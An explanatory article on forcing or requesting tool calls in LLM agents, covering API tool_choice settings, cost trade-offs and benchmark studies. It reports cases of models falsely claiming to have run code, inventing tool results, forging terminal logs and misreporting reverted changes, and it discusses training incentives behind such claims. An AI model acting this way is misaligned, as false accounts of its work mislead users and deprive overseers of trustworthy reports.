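# Requiring Tool Calls Before an Answer in LLM Agents: Effects on Guessing and on What Benchmarks Measure

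## How agents call tools and how a call can be required

On its own, a large language model only produces text, and what it states comes from its parametric memory, the patterns that training left in its numerical weights. It has no built-in calculator or web connection, so developers connect it to tools such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. Here, an agent is a language model that works through a task by calling such tools, often many times.

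Agents do not always use the tools they have. An agent with a code runner can still answer an arithmetic question from memory or by guessing, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether it was guessed or computed. Developers and the evaluators who test models therefore often add a tool requirement, a rule that the agent must call the tool and get a result before it answers. The rule is usually a sentence or two in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. People who build and test agents disagree about whether the rule improves answers and how it affects the test scores they use to compare models.

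### The tool-calling loop

To call a tool, the model only writes a structured request. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the prompts and tools, executes the calls and records what happens. Google's developer guide, *Function calling with the Gemini API*, includes the words "your responsibility" in the heading of the execution step.

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides tool calling into five steps. Suppose a user asks for the prime factors of 6,340,427, and the agent has one tool, `run_python`, which runs a short program and returns whatever the program prints.

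1. The harness sends the model the question together with a description of the tool: its name, what it does and which arguments it takes. The description becomes part of the prompt. OpenAI injects it into the system message, in a syntax on which it has trained the model, and bills it as input. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* opens with a line about having "access to a set of tools", lists the definitions, and puts the developer's own system prompt after them.
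2. The model returns a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. Nothing has run yet.

```
{"name": "run_python",
 "arguments": {"code": "n = 6340427; print([d for d in range(2, n) if n % d == 0])"}}
```

3. The harness reads the call and runs the program, which prints `[1861, 3407]`.
4. The harness sends a second request, containing the conversation so far plus the result, with an identifier that ties the result to its call.
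5. The model writes the answer, 1861 × 3407. It may also emit another call, in which case the harness goes round again.

The harness's record of all this (messages, executed calls, returned results, final answer) is the trace.

Factoring suits the purpose because finding the answer takes far more work than checking it. Someone who divides 6,340,427 by one prime after another finds no factor until 1861, the 284th prime, but can confirm the answer with a single multiplication. A model without the tool can try to work through those divisions in writing, or it can put down two four-digit numbers of about the right size. The product 1867 × 3401 looks as plausible as the correct one and even ends in the right digit, but it equals 6,349,667.

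A shortcut answer is one that the model recalls, guesses or estimates when the task or the instructions call for a computation or a lookup. It can be correct, since the term describes how the model arrived at the answer. If the task needed an executed call and the model answered without one, the failure is a tool skip. The loop allows this because the model may always reply in plain text at step 2. The reply may also leave out that the call was skipped; Halstead and Westover documented deceptive answers from OpenAI's o3-mini to requests beyond its abilities.

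### Asking for the call in words

The easiest way to require a call is to ask for it in the prompt. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* suggests the wording "Use the `get_weather` tool to answer". For the factoring agent, a developer might write, "Always call run_python to find the factors. Do not answer from memory or by estimation."

The model receives such a sentence as text, in the same prompt as the tool descriptions and the user's question. The sentence makes a call more likely, perhaps much more likely, but nothing in the software enforces it.

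An instruction that seems to require a tool call may only restrict the source of the answer. OpenAI's sample program, which has a toy horoscope tool, includes the instruction "Respond only with a horoscope generated by a tool." The program sends this instruction only with the second request, when the tool's result is already in the conversation. The Go version of the sample checks for a call to the horoscope tool in code and halts with an error if the first response doesn't contain one. A harness could instead ask the model again.

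### Forcing the call through the API

The harness reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), and most providers' APIs have a setting, usually named `tool_choice`, that restricts what the next response may be. A call that the developer compels in this way is a forced call. With OpenAI, the factoring agent's request would contain one of these two lines:

```
tool_choice: "required"
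tool_choice: {"type": "function", "name": "run_python"}
```

One setting requires the model to call at least one tool, and another requires it to make exactly one call to a named tool. The default, `auto`, lets the model make no call, one call or several, and `none` has the same effect as supplying no tools.

Other providers, including Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offer much the same choices under slightly different names. AWS's *ToolChoice* describes them for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies, and Red Hat's *Tool choice options reference* describes them for server software for organisations that host models themselves.

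| Provider | Model decides | Some tool forced | Named tool forced | Calls forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `auto` | `required` | object naming the function | `none` |
| Anthropic | `auto` | `any` | `tool` plus a name | `none` |
| Google | `auto` | `any` | `any` with a one-item list of allowed tools | `none` |
| Kimi | `auto` | `required` | object naming the function | `none` |
| AWS | `auto` | `any` | `tool`, on Claude 3 and Amazon Nova only | no such value |
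| Red Hat | `auto` | `required` | object naming the function | `none` |

Google also has a `validated` mode, in which the model can return either text or a tool call, but any call must match the declared format. This guards against malformed calls but doesn't require the model to call a tool.

These settings act on the output directly, unlike a sentence in the prompt. Anthropic's API forces a call by prefilling the reply, which means it writes the opening of the model's message and the model has to continue from there. As a result, the model gives no explanation before the call, even if the prompt asks for one.

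However, the setting guarantees only that one response contains a call, and the model still chooses the arguments. Albert (2024), in *Tool choice*, a tutorial for Anthropic's API whose current version runs on the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, gives an example. The forced tool prints sentiment scores for a tweet but takes those scores as its input, so the model had to make them up. For a tweet about an excellent meal, it supplied 0.95 positive, 0.02 negative and 0.03 neutral. The setting worked as designed, but no tool computed anything. A factoring agent could do the same by sending the code runner the program `print(1867, 3401)`. That would be a perfunctory call, meaning one that satisfies the requirement but contributes nothing to the answer.

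A model that is forced to call a tool can still make extra calls. In Albert's second example, the tweet's writer has four cats, adopts two more and asks readers to guess the total. The model made the forced sentiment call and also called a calculator with the numbers 4 and 2. A separate option limits the response to a single call. Red Hat warns that if the agent has no suitable tool, a forced call might lead the model to use an inappropriate tool or generate errors.

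No value of `tool_choice` controls how the model uses the result, either. After the code runner returns 1861 and 3407, the model writes its answer in a later response and may give different numbers, a failure called result ignoring.

The setting applies to one request at a time, so the model can still skip tool calls on later turns unless the harness sends the setting again. Kimi's documentation states this limit explicitly. If an agent needs ten lookups and only the first is forced, it could still guess at the other nine.

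### Why the setting cannot stay on

Forcing a call on every turn would prevent the agent from ever finishing. Red Hat says that under `required` the model cannot respond without a tool call, and AWS says that under its equivalent setting the model generates no text. In the factoring case, the first forced call returns the two factors. The second request has the same setting and forces another call, so the model might run the program again or multiply the factors back together. Because the model is never allowed to give the answer, the loop continues until it reaches a limit set by the harness.

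The usual solution is to force a tool call on the first turn and then go back to `auto`. When the agent must consult a source instead of answering from memory, Kimi recommends sending `required` with the first request and switching to `auto` once the retrieval is done. The factoring agent would make its forced call to `run_python`, receive the factors, and answer in plain text under `auto`.

Changing `tool_choice` during a conversation can force the provider to process earlier messages again. Providers normally cache what they have already processed and reuse it in later requests. Kimi keeps the whole cache when `tool_choice` changes, while Anthropic keeps the cached tool definitions and system prompt but invalidates the cached messages.

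Another option is to make answering a tool call. Albert builds a customer-service bot that can reach the user only through a tool named `send_text_to_user`, so the setting can stay on `any` permanently. But a forced call is then weak evidence of a lookup, because the model can meet the requirement by sending its own words. When Albert sent the bot a line of gibberish, it texted the user through the tool to ask what they needed.

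### Forced calls and thinking

Many current models generate reasoning, which providers call thinking, before they answer or call a tool. If the API forces the response to begin with a call, the model cannot generate this reasoning first.

Albert's token counts show the effect (a token is a word or a piece of one). Under `auto`, Claude Haiku 5.5 used 159 thinking tokens on the meal tweet and 73 on the cat tweet. With the sentiment tool forced, it used none on either. These are single runs, but Anthropic describes the same behavior in general for models with adaptive thinking, which set the length of their own thinking. If such a model accepts a forced call, its response starts with the call and contains no thinking.

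Anthropic has dealt with the conflict by withdrawing forced calls from most of its newer models. On Claude Fable 5.1, `any` and `tool` return an error. Anthropic explains that thinking is always on for this model and a forced call would skip it, so the model would write its reasoning into the tool's arguments and make them worse. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, as of early December 2026, the same restriction applies to both of those models and to Claude Opus 5.5. Albert adds Claude Sonnet 5.5 and says Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced calls. For older models with manually enabled thinking, Anthropic allows only `auto` and `none`.

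Other providers restrict forced calls less. Kimi rejects a request that names a specific tool while thinking is on, but states no such conflict for `required`. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* does not list a ban on forced calls among the limits of GPT-6 Astra, though it does say that developers cannot switch off the model's reasoning and must use the newer of two interfaces for tool calls. One of Google's samples forces calls on Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is part of a series of models that think before acting.

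So a developer who moves the factoring agent to Claude Fable 5.2 loses the API setting and has to go back to asking for the call in the prompt. Anthropic recommends this, saying that Fable 5.1 "follows explicit tool instructions reliably", but gives no figures. How often a plain request for a call succeeds therefore matters a great deal with these models.

### What a correct answer is evidence of

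Suppose two agents are asked to factor a number, and both answer 1861 × 3407. One ran a program to find the factors, and the other happened to recall them. Both get full marks under final-answer scoring, in which the grader checks only whether the last answer is correct.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is for. A score is valid to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. If a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is said to measure only how often an agent factors numbers correctly, the two agents deserve the same score. If it is said to measure how well agents use tools, the second agent gets credit for something it did not do. Running the same model on the same tasks without tools gives a no-tool baseline, which is a rough estimate of how much of a score might come from answers produced without tools.

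Developers and evaluators disagree about whether agents should be required to call tools. Some would require the call because nobody can rely on an answer that may be a guess. Others would let the model decide, since a call takes time and costs money, and is wasted when the model already has the answer. A third group would keep the agent's instructions the same but change the tasks so that they can't be solved without the tool, which would make a correct answer evidence that the agent called it.

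## The case for requiring a tool call before an answer

Supporters of a tool requirement argue that a model allowed to answer without calling a tool will sometimes guess. It may present the guess as a computation, even adding "I ran the code", and readers can't tell the difference from the answer alone. People also tend to give agents questions they can't easily answer themselves, and they can rarely check the result as quickly as they could check a factorization by multiplying the factors.

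A tool-call requirement can be enforced without relying on the model's account of how it got the answer. The harness can check the trace for an executed call to `run_python` and hold back any answer without one.

Requiring a tool call can be worthwhile even if an agent rarely guesses. In *How to enforce tool (Website Data Store) use in Conversational Agent?*, a post on Google's developer forum, Fathoms described an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash that was supposed to search a website's data before every reply. It answered roughly 5 to 10% of questions without searching, often with web pages and email addresses that did not exist. Answers based on a search were usually very accurate. These are one developer's estimates, and the prompt already called the search mandatory, so the post is also a complaint that the agent didn't follow instructions. Still, a customer can't tell whether an email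 address from this agent is invented.

### Reports of work that never happened

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming from a free chat service that had no tools and ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. In 450 of them, the user assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked, such as running code or opening a web page. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these cases. Among the most frequent kinds of request, it refused least often when compliance was easiest to fake.

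Later coding assistants can run programs and change files, but they also report work they have not done. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a catalogue of failures by such assistants, lists 86 incidents in which the assistant claimed without evidence to have taken an action or investigated a problem. In one, it repeatedly said that it had reverted an unauthorized configuration change when it had not. Another 53 incidents involved forged evidence, such as fake terminal logs. The catalogue cannot show how often these failures happen, because the number of sessions without incidents is unknown. But forged logs make asking the model to show its work a less reliable remedy for false claims.

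### The factoring test on o1-preview and o1

Halstead and Westover measured how often a model gives a false account of its method. They tested o1-preview and o1, two OpenAI reasoning models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of how often current models do this.

Halstead and Westover gave both models a short program that factors 6,340,427 by trying one divisor after another, and asked for the program's output. The prompt told them to carry out the algorithm exactly, without shortcuts, and then to determine whether they had failed to do so. The models had no code tool, so to comply they would have had to work through 1,860 candidate divisors in their own reasoning.

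The researchers requested 30 completions from each model for each of five prompt versions, three of which contained a false hint that the number was prime.

| Prompt | o1-preview: admitted not following the program | o1-preview: falsely said it had | o1: admitted | o1: falsely said it had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False "expected output" | 19 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| 2. Same hint, more exact closing question | 19 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
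| 3. Comment calling the number prime | 11 | 12 | 1 | 26 |
| 4. No hint | 3 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| 5. No hint, self-assessment in a separate part | 8 | 22 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 60 | 61 | 3 | 123 |

In the remaining runs the model made neither statement, usually because it gave only a number or the request hit a rate limit. By these counts, o1-preview gave a false assurance in about 40% of runs and o1 in 82%. The post's summary gives 6.7% and 27%, which match neither the totals nor any single row. The table is a better guide than the summary, but its first row for o1-preview adds up to 31 runs instead of 30. In the 126 runs where o1 said whether it had followed the program, it admitted the truth in 3.

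Halstead and Westover suspect that the models learned this in training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method used to train its o-series models. The models learn the text of safety specifications and learn to reason about them before answering. In the second phase, a grader scores the model's output without seeing its reasoning, and the scores shape the model's later behavior.

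Suppose a training task requires a particular method, and the model has reached an answer by a different one. It can start again, admit the change of method, or falsely claim that it used the required one. The grader can't check the method, so it scores the false claim as full compliance, at least as high as the admission. Training then reinforces the false claim. Halstead and Westover add the condition that if the answer is wrong, an admission of doubt should lose fewer points than a confident claim. Lying is therefore advantageous mainly when the model predicts that the required method would have given the same answer.

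The evidence for this explanation is mixed. OpenAI left the second phase out of o1-preview's training, so the higher rate for o1 is what the hypothesis predicts. However, Halstead and Westover acknowledge that the two models may differ in other ways.

The effects of the hints are harder to reconcile with this explanation. A false hint that the number is prime should make the model more confident in its answer, and so more willing to lie about the method. The o3-mini results roughly fit this, since removing the comment about a prime number made false assurances much rarer. But removing that comment, which is the only difference between prompts 3 and 4, raised the false assurances from 12 to 15 for o1-preview and from 26 to 30 for o1. Halstead and Westover also consider whether a request to check thousands of divisors by hand is so absurd that a model takes it as an invitation to pretend.

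The case for a tool requirement does not depend on which explanation is right. The prompts required an exact method in capital letters, and the models mostly replied that they had used it. Another prompt tells the model to run a program, not to "simulate" the run, and then to certify that it complied. A model without a code tool could not truthfully certify this.

In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce found similar behavior in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have run code when it had not. O'Brien and colleagues quote Transluce's finding that o3 "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and then defends the fabrications at length when the user questions them.

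### Agents that had the tool and answered without it

A model without tools that is asked to run a program and report the result can only honestly say that it can't. Cases where the model had a tool available are more important to the argument for requiring tool calls.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated tools for jobs such as looking up the weather and booking appointments. The study counted runs in which the model reported a tool's result even though no call had executed. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never did this, Gemini-2.0-Flash did it in 38.5% of runs, and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B did it in 42.5%. These rates are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged. In a smaller comparison, four OpenAI models made confident claims without a successful call in 13.8% of runs with simulated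 tools and 11.6% with real ones, so the simulation alone does not explain the problem.

Such answers can score well. A simple text-matching grader accepted 63.4% of Gemini-2.0-Flash's answers because they mentioned the right city or event. When Gurram checked the same runs against their traces, only 5.6% were correct.

Among the proprietary models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The harness prioritized the final answer and ended the run before executing the request, so the answer contained a guess at what the tool would return. The interface can also change how often a model makes calls. Qwen2.5-14B made calls in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

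This supports enforcing the rule in software more than writing it in a prompt. The models were already generating tool requests, so another instruction to do so would probably have changed little. A harness that ran the request before accepting an answer would have removed the main cause. An answer can also be worded as if a call had run when none did. *ToolFailBench* (2026) records answers that attribute plausible values to a named tool that never returned them.

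### Optional tools and confident wrong answers

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, measured how often a model gives a confident wrong answer when it can use a tool but doesn't have to. They tested two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the tool could search Wikipedia. They chose 200 factual questions that each required combining several facts and that the base model had got wrong in all five attempts without tools.

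| Version of the model | 7 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no tools | 62% | 68% |
| Base model, tools optional | 41% | 50% |
| Search-R1 training | 24% | 32% |
| CARL training | 9% | 14% |

The first row measures willingness to guess more than accuracy, since the researchers picked questions that the model could not answer from memory. The second row does support a requirement, because the larger model could have searched but still gave a confident wrong answer to 41% of questions whose answers it had no realistic chance of knowing.

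The other two rows are versions of the model with further training. Search-R1 is an earlier method that rewards the model for correct final answers. CARL, which Kumar and colleagues developed at Microsoft, splits each run into segments: writing a call, extracting what matters from the result, and answering. A second component, the critic, estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each boundary between segments. Each segment before the last gets credit equal to the change in that estimate:

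credit = estimate after the segment − estimate before it

For the last segment, the actual outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) replaces the later estimate. Suppose the critic estimates the chance of success at 0.2 before a search and 0.6 after it. The search is credited with 0.4, even if the model then answers wrongly. If it does, the last segment's credit is minus the critic's estimate just before that segment. The model can therefore learn that searching was right even though the answer was wrong, which is much less clear from a single reward for the whole run.

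The 9% rate leaves 91% of the CARL model's answers, and many of these must have been refusals or hedged replies rather than correct answers. The model got fewer than half the questions right on each of the three benchmarks that supplied the test questions, and the test used only questions that the base model had failed. For a reader worried about disguised guesses, this is still an improvement, because a hedged reply gives some warning.

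The test didn't include a version in which the model had to search every time, so it can't show how much a requirement alone would have reduced the 41%. Elsewhere in the study, the larger model scored almost the same when prompted to use tools on every question as when the prompt left the choice open, averaging 43.4 and 43.0 respectively across five benchmarks.

### Stopping at a plausible guess

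Tasks with several steps offer more chances to guess. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system from small open-weight Qwen3 models, in which a coordinating model gives work to three helpers that search the web, run Python code and read files. With thinking switched off, the coordinator often answered with a plausible guess from memory without checking it against a source.

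One of their questions asks for the castle in the city where the performer of "Never Too Loud" was formed. With no tools, the model assumed the city was London and answered "Tower of London". With tools, it made five searches. The first three returned nothing, but a refined query identified the band as Danko Jones, from Toronto, and another search found Casa Loma. A wrong guess at the first step would have spoiled every later step, however carefully the model handled it.

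Thinking reduced the premature guesses without increasing tool calls. When thinking was turned on for the coordinator, average tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, while accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of tool-heavy assistant tasks, rose from 12.7% to 23.0%. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 20% to 55% and the coordinator stopped making tool calls. On some questions, thinking had the opposite effect. In one example, the coordinator did a computation in its reasoning instead of using the code tool, and confidently gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without thinking. Żywot and colleagues give selected examples of these failures but don't count them, so it is unclear how many a tool-call requirement would have prevented.

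In *WebChoreArena*, a benchmark of tedious web chores, Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 215 tasks that involve calculation and told agents they could use a web-based calculator if they needed one. GPT-5 used it only twice, but Claude Sonnet 4 used it 118 times, so the reluctance to use the tool was specific to GPT-5 and not general to agents.

The experiment gives little reason to require either model to use the calculator. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 33.0% both with and without it, and often used it for sums that did not need it. GPT-5's score fell from 50.2% to 47.4% with the calculator, but it used the calculator only twice, which can hardly account for the drop. Miyai and colleagues suggest that recent models may calculate well enough on their own, and they found very few arithmetic mistakes by GPT-5. In one task, it had to average prices across more than 100 categories, and its result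 was wrong only in the second decimal place.

GPT-5 often took a different shortcut, answering before it had opened all the pages a task required. A rule requiring one tool call would not prevent this, since the agent had already made many. The rule would have to require the agent to open every page the answer depends on, and someone would have to know in advance which pages those are.

### Better training or better tools instead

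Opponents of requiring tool calls can accept nearly all of this evidence and still argue that the models needed access to tools, or training in when to use them, and that a rule in the prompt provides neither.

They are largely right about access. The chat service that O'Brien and colleagues studied had no tools, and neither did o1-preview and o1 in the factoring test, so telling those models to call a tool would have given them another instruction they could not follow. But access alone was not enough in the tests by Gurram and by Kumar and colleagues, where the models had tools and still gave many answers without using them.

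Training is a stronger alternative to requiring a tool call. CARL cut confident wrong answers from 41% to 9% for the larger model, and no study here shows a requirement doing as well. More frequent tool use doesn't explain all of that gain. On questions beyond the base model's knowledge, the CARL model called a tool 97.8% of the time and the Search-R1 model 95.4%, but their confident-wrong rates were 9% and 24%. Although the samples were not identical, the comparison suggests that much of CARL's advantage came from writing better queries, reading the results better, or not answering when the results didn't help. Requiring the Search-R1 model to call a tool every time would therefore have left most of that difference in place.

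But a developer may not have that option. One CARL training run for the larger model took about 50 hours on eight high-end graphics processors and required access to the model's weights. Most developers who use a proprietary model through an API cannot train it this way, but they can add a sentence to the prompt requiring a tool call or have the harness reject answers without one.

The enforcement method matters because a forced call can cut out thinking, and thinking helped the coordinator in Żywot and colleagues' system stop guessing. A harness can avoid this by letting the model think and then checking the trace for a call, but this requires an extra attempt whenever the model skips the tool.

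Better training also only partly resolves the original complaint. A training result describes a rate over many questions, while a reader usually wants to know about one answer. If a model guesses in 1 case out of 100, someone reading a drug dose or a tax figure still can't tell whether that answer is a guess. A trace can at least show that a lookup took place, and for some work that record may justify requiring calls that turn out to be unnecessary.

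The record has limits, since a model can make a perfunctory call or ignore the result. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) enforced a call in every run and made the result unusable, and 14.10% of the responses were still dishonest.

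## The case for letting the model decide

A tool-call requirement applies to every question, including those the agent could have answered correctly without a tool. On those questions, the call can't improve the answer but adds cost and delay, and a wrong or irrelevant result may lead the agent to abandon a right answer.

Supporters of letting the model decide also see that decision as part of the ability being tested. Outside a benchmark, an agent usually has several tools, and nobody tells it which questions need one. A test that forces a call on every question can't distinguish an agent that would search only when its memory is insufficient from one that would search every time. It measures how well the model writes queries and reads results, but not whether the model would have searched unprompted.

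A fixed rule is also hard to write because models differ in what they can do without tools. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open-weight models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without tools. They counted a calculator as necessary for a model on any problem the model got wrong at least once. By that standard, Qwen3-8B needed one for 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. A rule that always required the calculator would therefore force unnecessary calls on most of the problems for Qwen and about half of them for Llama.

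### What unnecessary calls cost

According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, web searches cost $10 per 1,000, plus the cost of the tokens they bring in. A service that answers a million questions a month and requires one search for each would pay $10,000 in search fees. If the model searched on only 32% of the questions, as GPT-5.5 did in a test described below, the fees would be $3,200.

Reading a web page costs money too. Anthropic estimates that an average page is about 2,500 tokens, which costs one cent with Claude Opus 5.5, as much as the search itself. Search results stay in the conversation, and Anthropic bills them as input again on later turns, though at a large discount if they are cached. A calculator on the developer's own server costs almost nothing to run, so requiring a call to it mostly adds a round trip to the model and makes the user wait longer.

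Many tool calls do not improve the answer. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compared image-handling agents with a tool-free reference and found that most calls fell on items the reference already answered correctly. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a filter that blocks some calls before they run, which reduced the average from 2.73 calls per task to 1.02, mainly by removing calls that would have left the model's answer unchanged.

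### How a call can spoil a right answer

In *ReVision*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on 11,572 questions about images, with and without search and code tools. Average accuracy rose from 57.8% without tools to 60.1% with them. But the model was right without tools and wrong with them on 9.70% of the questions, so it must have gone from wrong to right on about 12%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a model sometimes changes its answer when asked the same question twice, even without tools.

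Żywot and colleagues describe two ways tool calls can make an answer worse. In one case, the model knew the correct value of an identifier, but the search helper returned a different one, and the code helper computed the final answer from the wrong value. In other cases, every search returned nothing, and the model replaced a correct answer with "insufficient information".

Wrong tool outputs don't always lead models to wrong answers. In *ToolGate*, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 (13.9%) of the 309 calls where the tool's output was wrong and the model's answer just before the call was right. Pan and colleagues found another possible cause of errors: the model's reasoning was 60.5% to 89.8% shorter per turn when tools were available. The model may have relied on search results instead of examining the image, although Pan and colleagues caution that shorter reasoning alone doesn't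 explain why an answer was wrong.

Even a tool that works perfectly may not improve accuracy overall. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) uses the term "tool-use tax" for the accuracy a model loses by working in the tool-calling format. In tests that added distracting text to the questions, step-by-step reasoning without tools was the most accurate set-up for every combination of task and model, apart from oracle conditions, which give a model help it would not have in practice. Running the tools improved accuracy, but often by less than the format reduced it. The loss was larger in multi-step arithmetic, where one early error spoils the later steps, than in questions that involved looking up facts.

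### Need and utility

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a particular call was worth making by running each model on each question with no tool, with a required call, and with the choice left to the model. They scored each answer from 0 to 1.

A model needs the tool for question x if its score without the tool is below an acceptable level. The utility of the tool is the change that the required call makes:

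Δ(x) = s_always(x) − s_none(x)

Utility can be negative, and it cannot exceed 1 − s_none(x). If a model already scores 1 without the tool, a call cannot raise the score and may lower it. Need depends on the model and the question, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

One test question asks for a paragraph on "Sky Blue". Without search, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B described the color. A grading model split the answer into claims, checked them on the web and found all of them correct. When search was required, it returned results about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and Sky Blue FC, an American women's team. The model wrote about the two clubs, and only 58% of its claims passed the check.

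```
need:     s_none = 1.0, above the 0.9 threshold, so no need
utility:  0.58 − 1.0 = −0.42
```

The search tool worked correctly here, but the question was ambiguous, and the results led the model to switch from an interpretation it could handle to one on which it made mistakes. For another question in the set, about "CDA01", the search immediately finds a sensor for measuring electric current, which few models would know from memory.

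### Results on the entity task

Both questions come from the entity task, which covers 500 people, places, products and other names that Wu and colleagues drew from real ChatGPT conversations. Only 262 have a Wikipedia page. The table shows average scores, with the share of questions searched in parentheses. The last column is based on the better of the no-search and required-search answers to each question.

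| Model | No search | Search required | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
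| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

The best evidence for letting the model decide is the result for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test. Requiring it to search on every question tripled the number of searches but raised its score by only 0.01.

An average can hide the cases in which search made GPT-OSS-120B's answers worse. Wu and colleagues sorted the model's answers by score into low, middle and high bands, with the high band starting at 0.9. Of the 350 questions on which it needed help, search moved 154 into a higher band, left 188 in the same band and moved 8 into a lower one. Of the 150 it had already answered well, 48 fell to a lower band. Some of those 48 drops are to be expected, because an answer in the top band can only stay there or fall, and the grading is somewhat noisy.

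The same table contains the strongest evidence against letting the model decide. No model scored higher when it was free to choose than when it had to search. Mistral scored 0.83 when required to search. When free to choose, it never searched and scored 0.70, the same as without search, so it lost the whole benefit of the tool. (An appendix gives 172 searches for Mistral when it was free to choose, but the identical score fits zero better.)

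### Calculator tasks and other searches

When the tool was a calculator instead of a search engine, the value of requiring its use depended heavily on the task. Wu and colleagues used school-style word problems with large numbers substituted in, products of two to seven factors, and squares of numbers up to 40 digits long. Each cell gives the scores with no calculator, with the calculator required, and with the choice left to the model.

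| Model | Word problems | Products | Large squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.11 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.62 / 0.57 / 0.61 | 0.42 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.60 / 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.59 / 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
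| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.52 / 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.00 / 0.66 / 0.35 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.18 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.17 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |

On the word problems, requiring the calculator lowered the scores of six of the seven models. The calculator does the arithmetic correctly, but the model still has to work out which calculation the problem calls for and use the result properly. Llama3.2-3B did this so badly that the calculator corrected 10 of its answers and made 219 correct ones wrong. Mistral's score fell by nearly half when it had to use the calculator but hardly changed when it could choose whether to. Wu and colleagues also limited answers to 512 tokens, which may have left some models too little room to reason.

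By contrast, most of these models can't compute large squares unaided. Five of the seven used the calculator every time when free to choose, and GPT-OSS-120B did so 97% of the time, so requiring it could add almost no calls. Mistral, again the exception, skipped the calculator on 305 of the 656 squares that the calculator would have corrected.

Wu and colleagues ran two more search tasks, and in each of them one model scored highest when it could choose whether to search. On questions from real users, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 with search required and 0.57 when it chose. On short factual questions from an existing benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65, 0.57 and 0.66 respectively, so its margin over no search was tiny. Across all 42 combinations of model and task, models that could choose scored higher than when a tool call was required in 8, lower in 9 and the same to two decimal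 places in 25.

### Why the best choice in hindsight is out of reach

The gap between GPT-5.5's 0.94 in hindsight and its 0.85 when it chose probably overstates what better judgment could gain, because no agent could follow the hindsight policy in practice. That policy runs every question both ways, grades both answers and keeps the better one. An agent has to decide before it sees the search results, and outside a benchmark it has no grader to consult afterward.

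Luck also raises the hindsight score. Suppose a model gets each question right 85% of the time and search makes no difference. If its two attempts are independent, both fail only 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, so keeping the better one gives a score of 97.75%. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, so some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 must come from having two attempts.

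A more realistic rule would use only what is known before the call. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of the six open-weight models to predict whether the model needed help. On the entity task, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.72 to 0.76, matching its score with search required, while it searched on 28% fewer questions. Mistral's score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Classifiers trained to predict utility did less well, probably because they would have had to predict what the search engine would return.

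### How well models judge their own need

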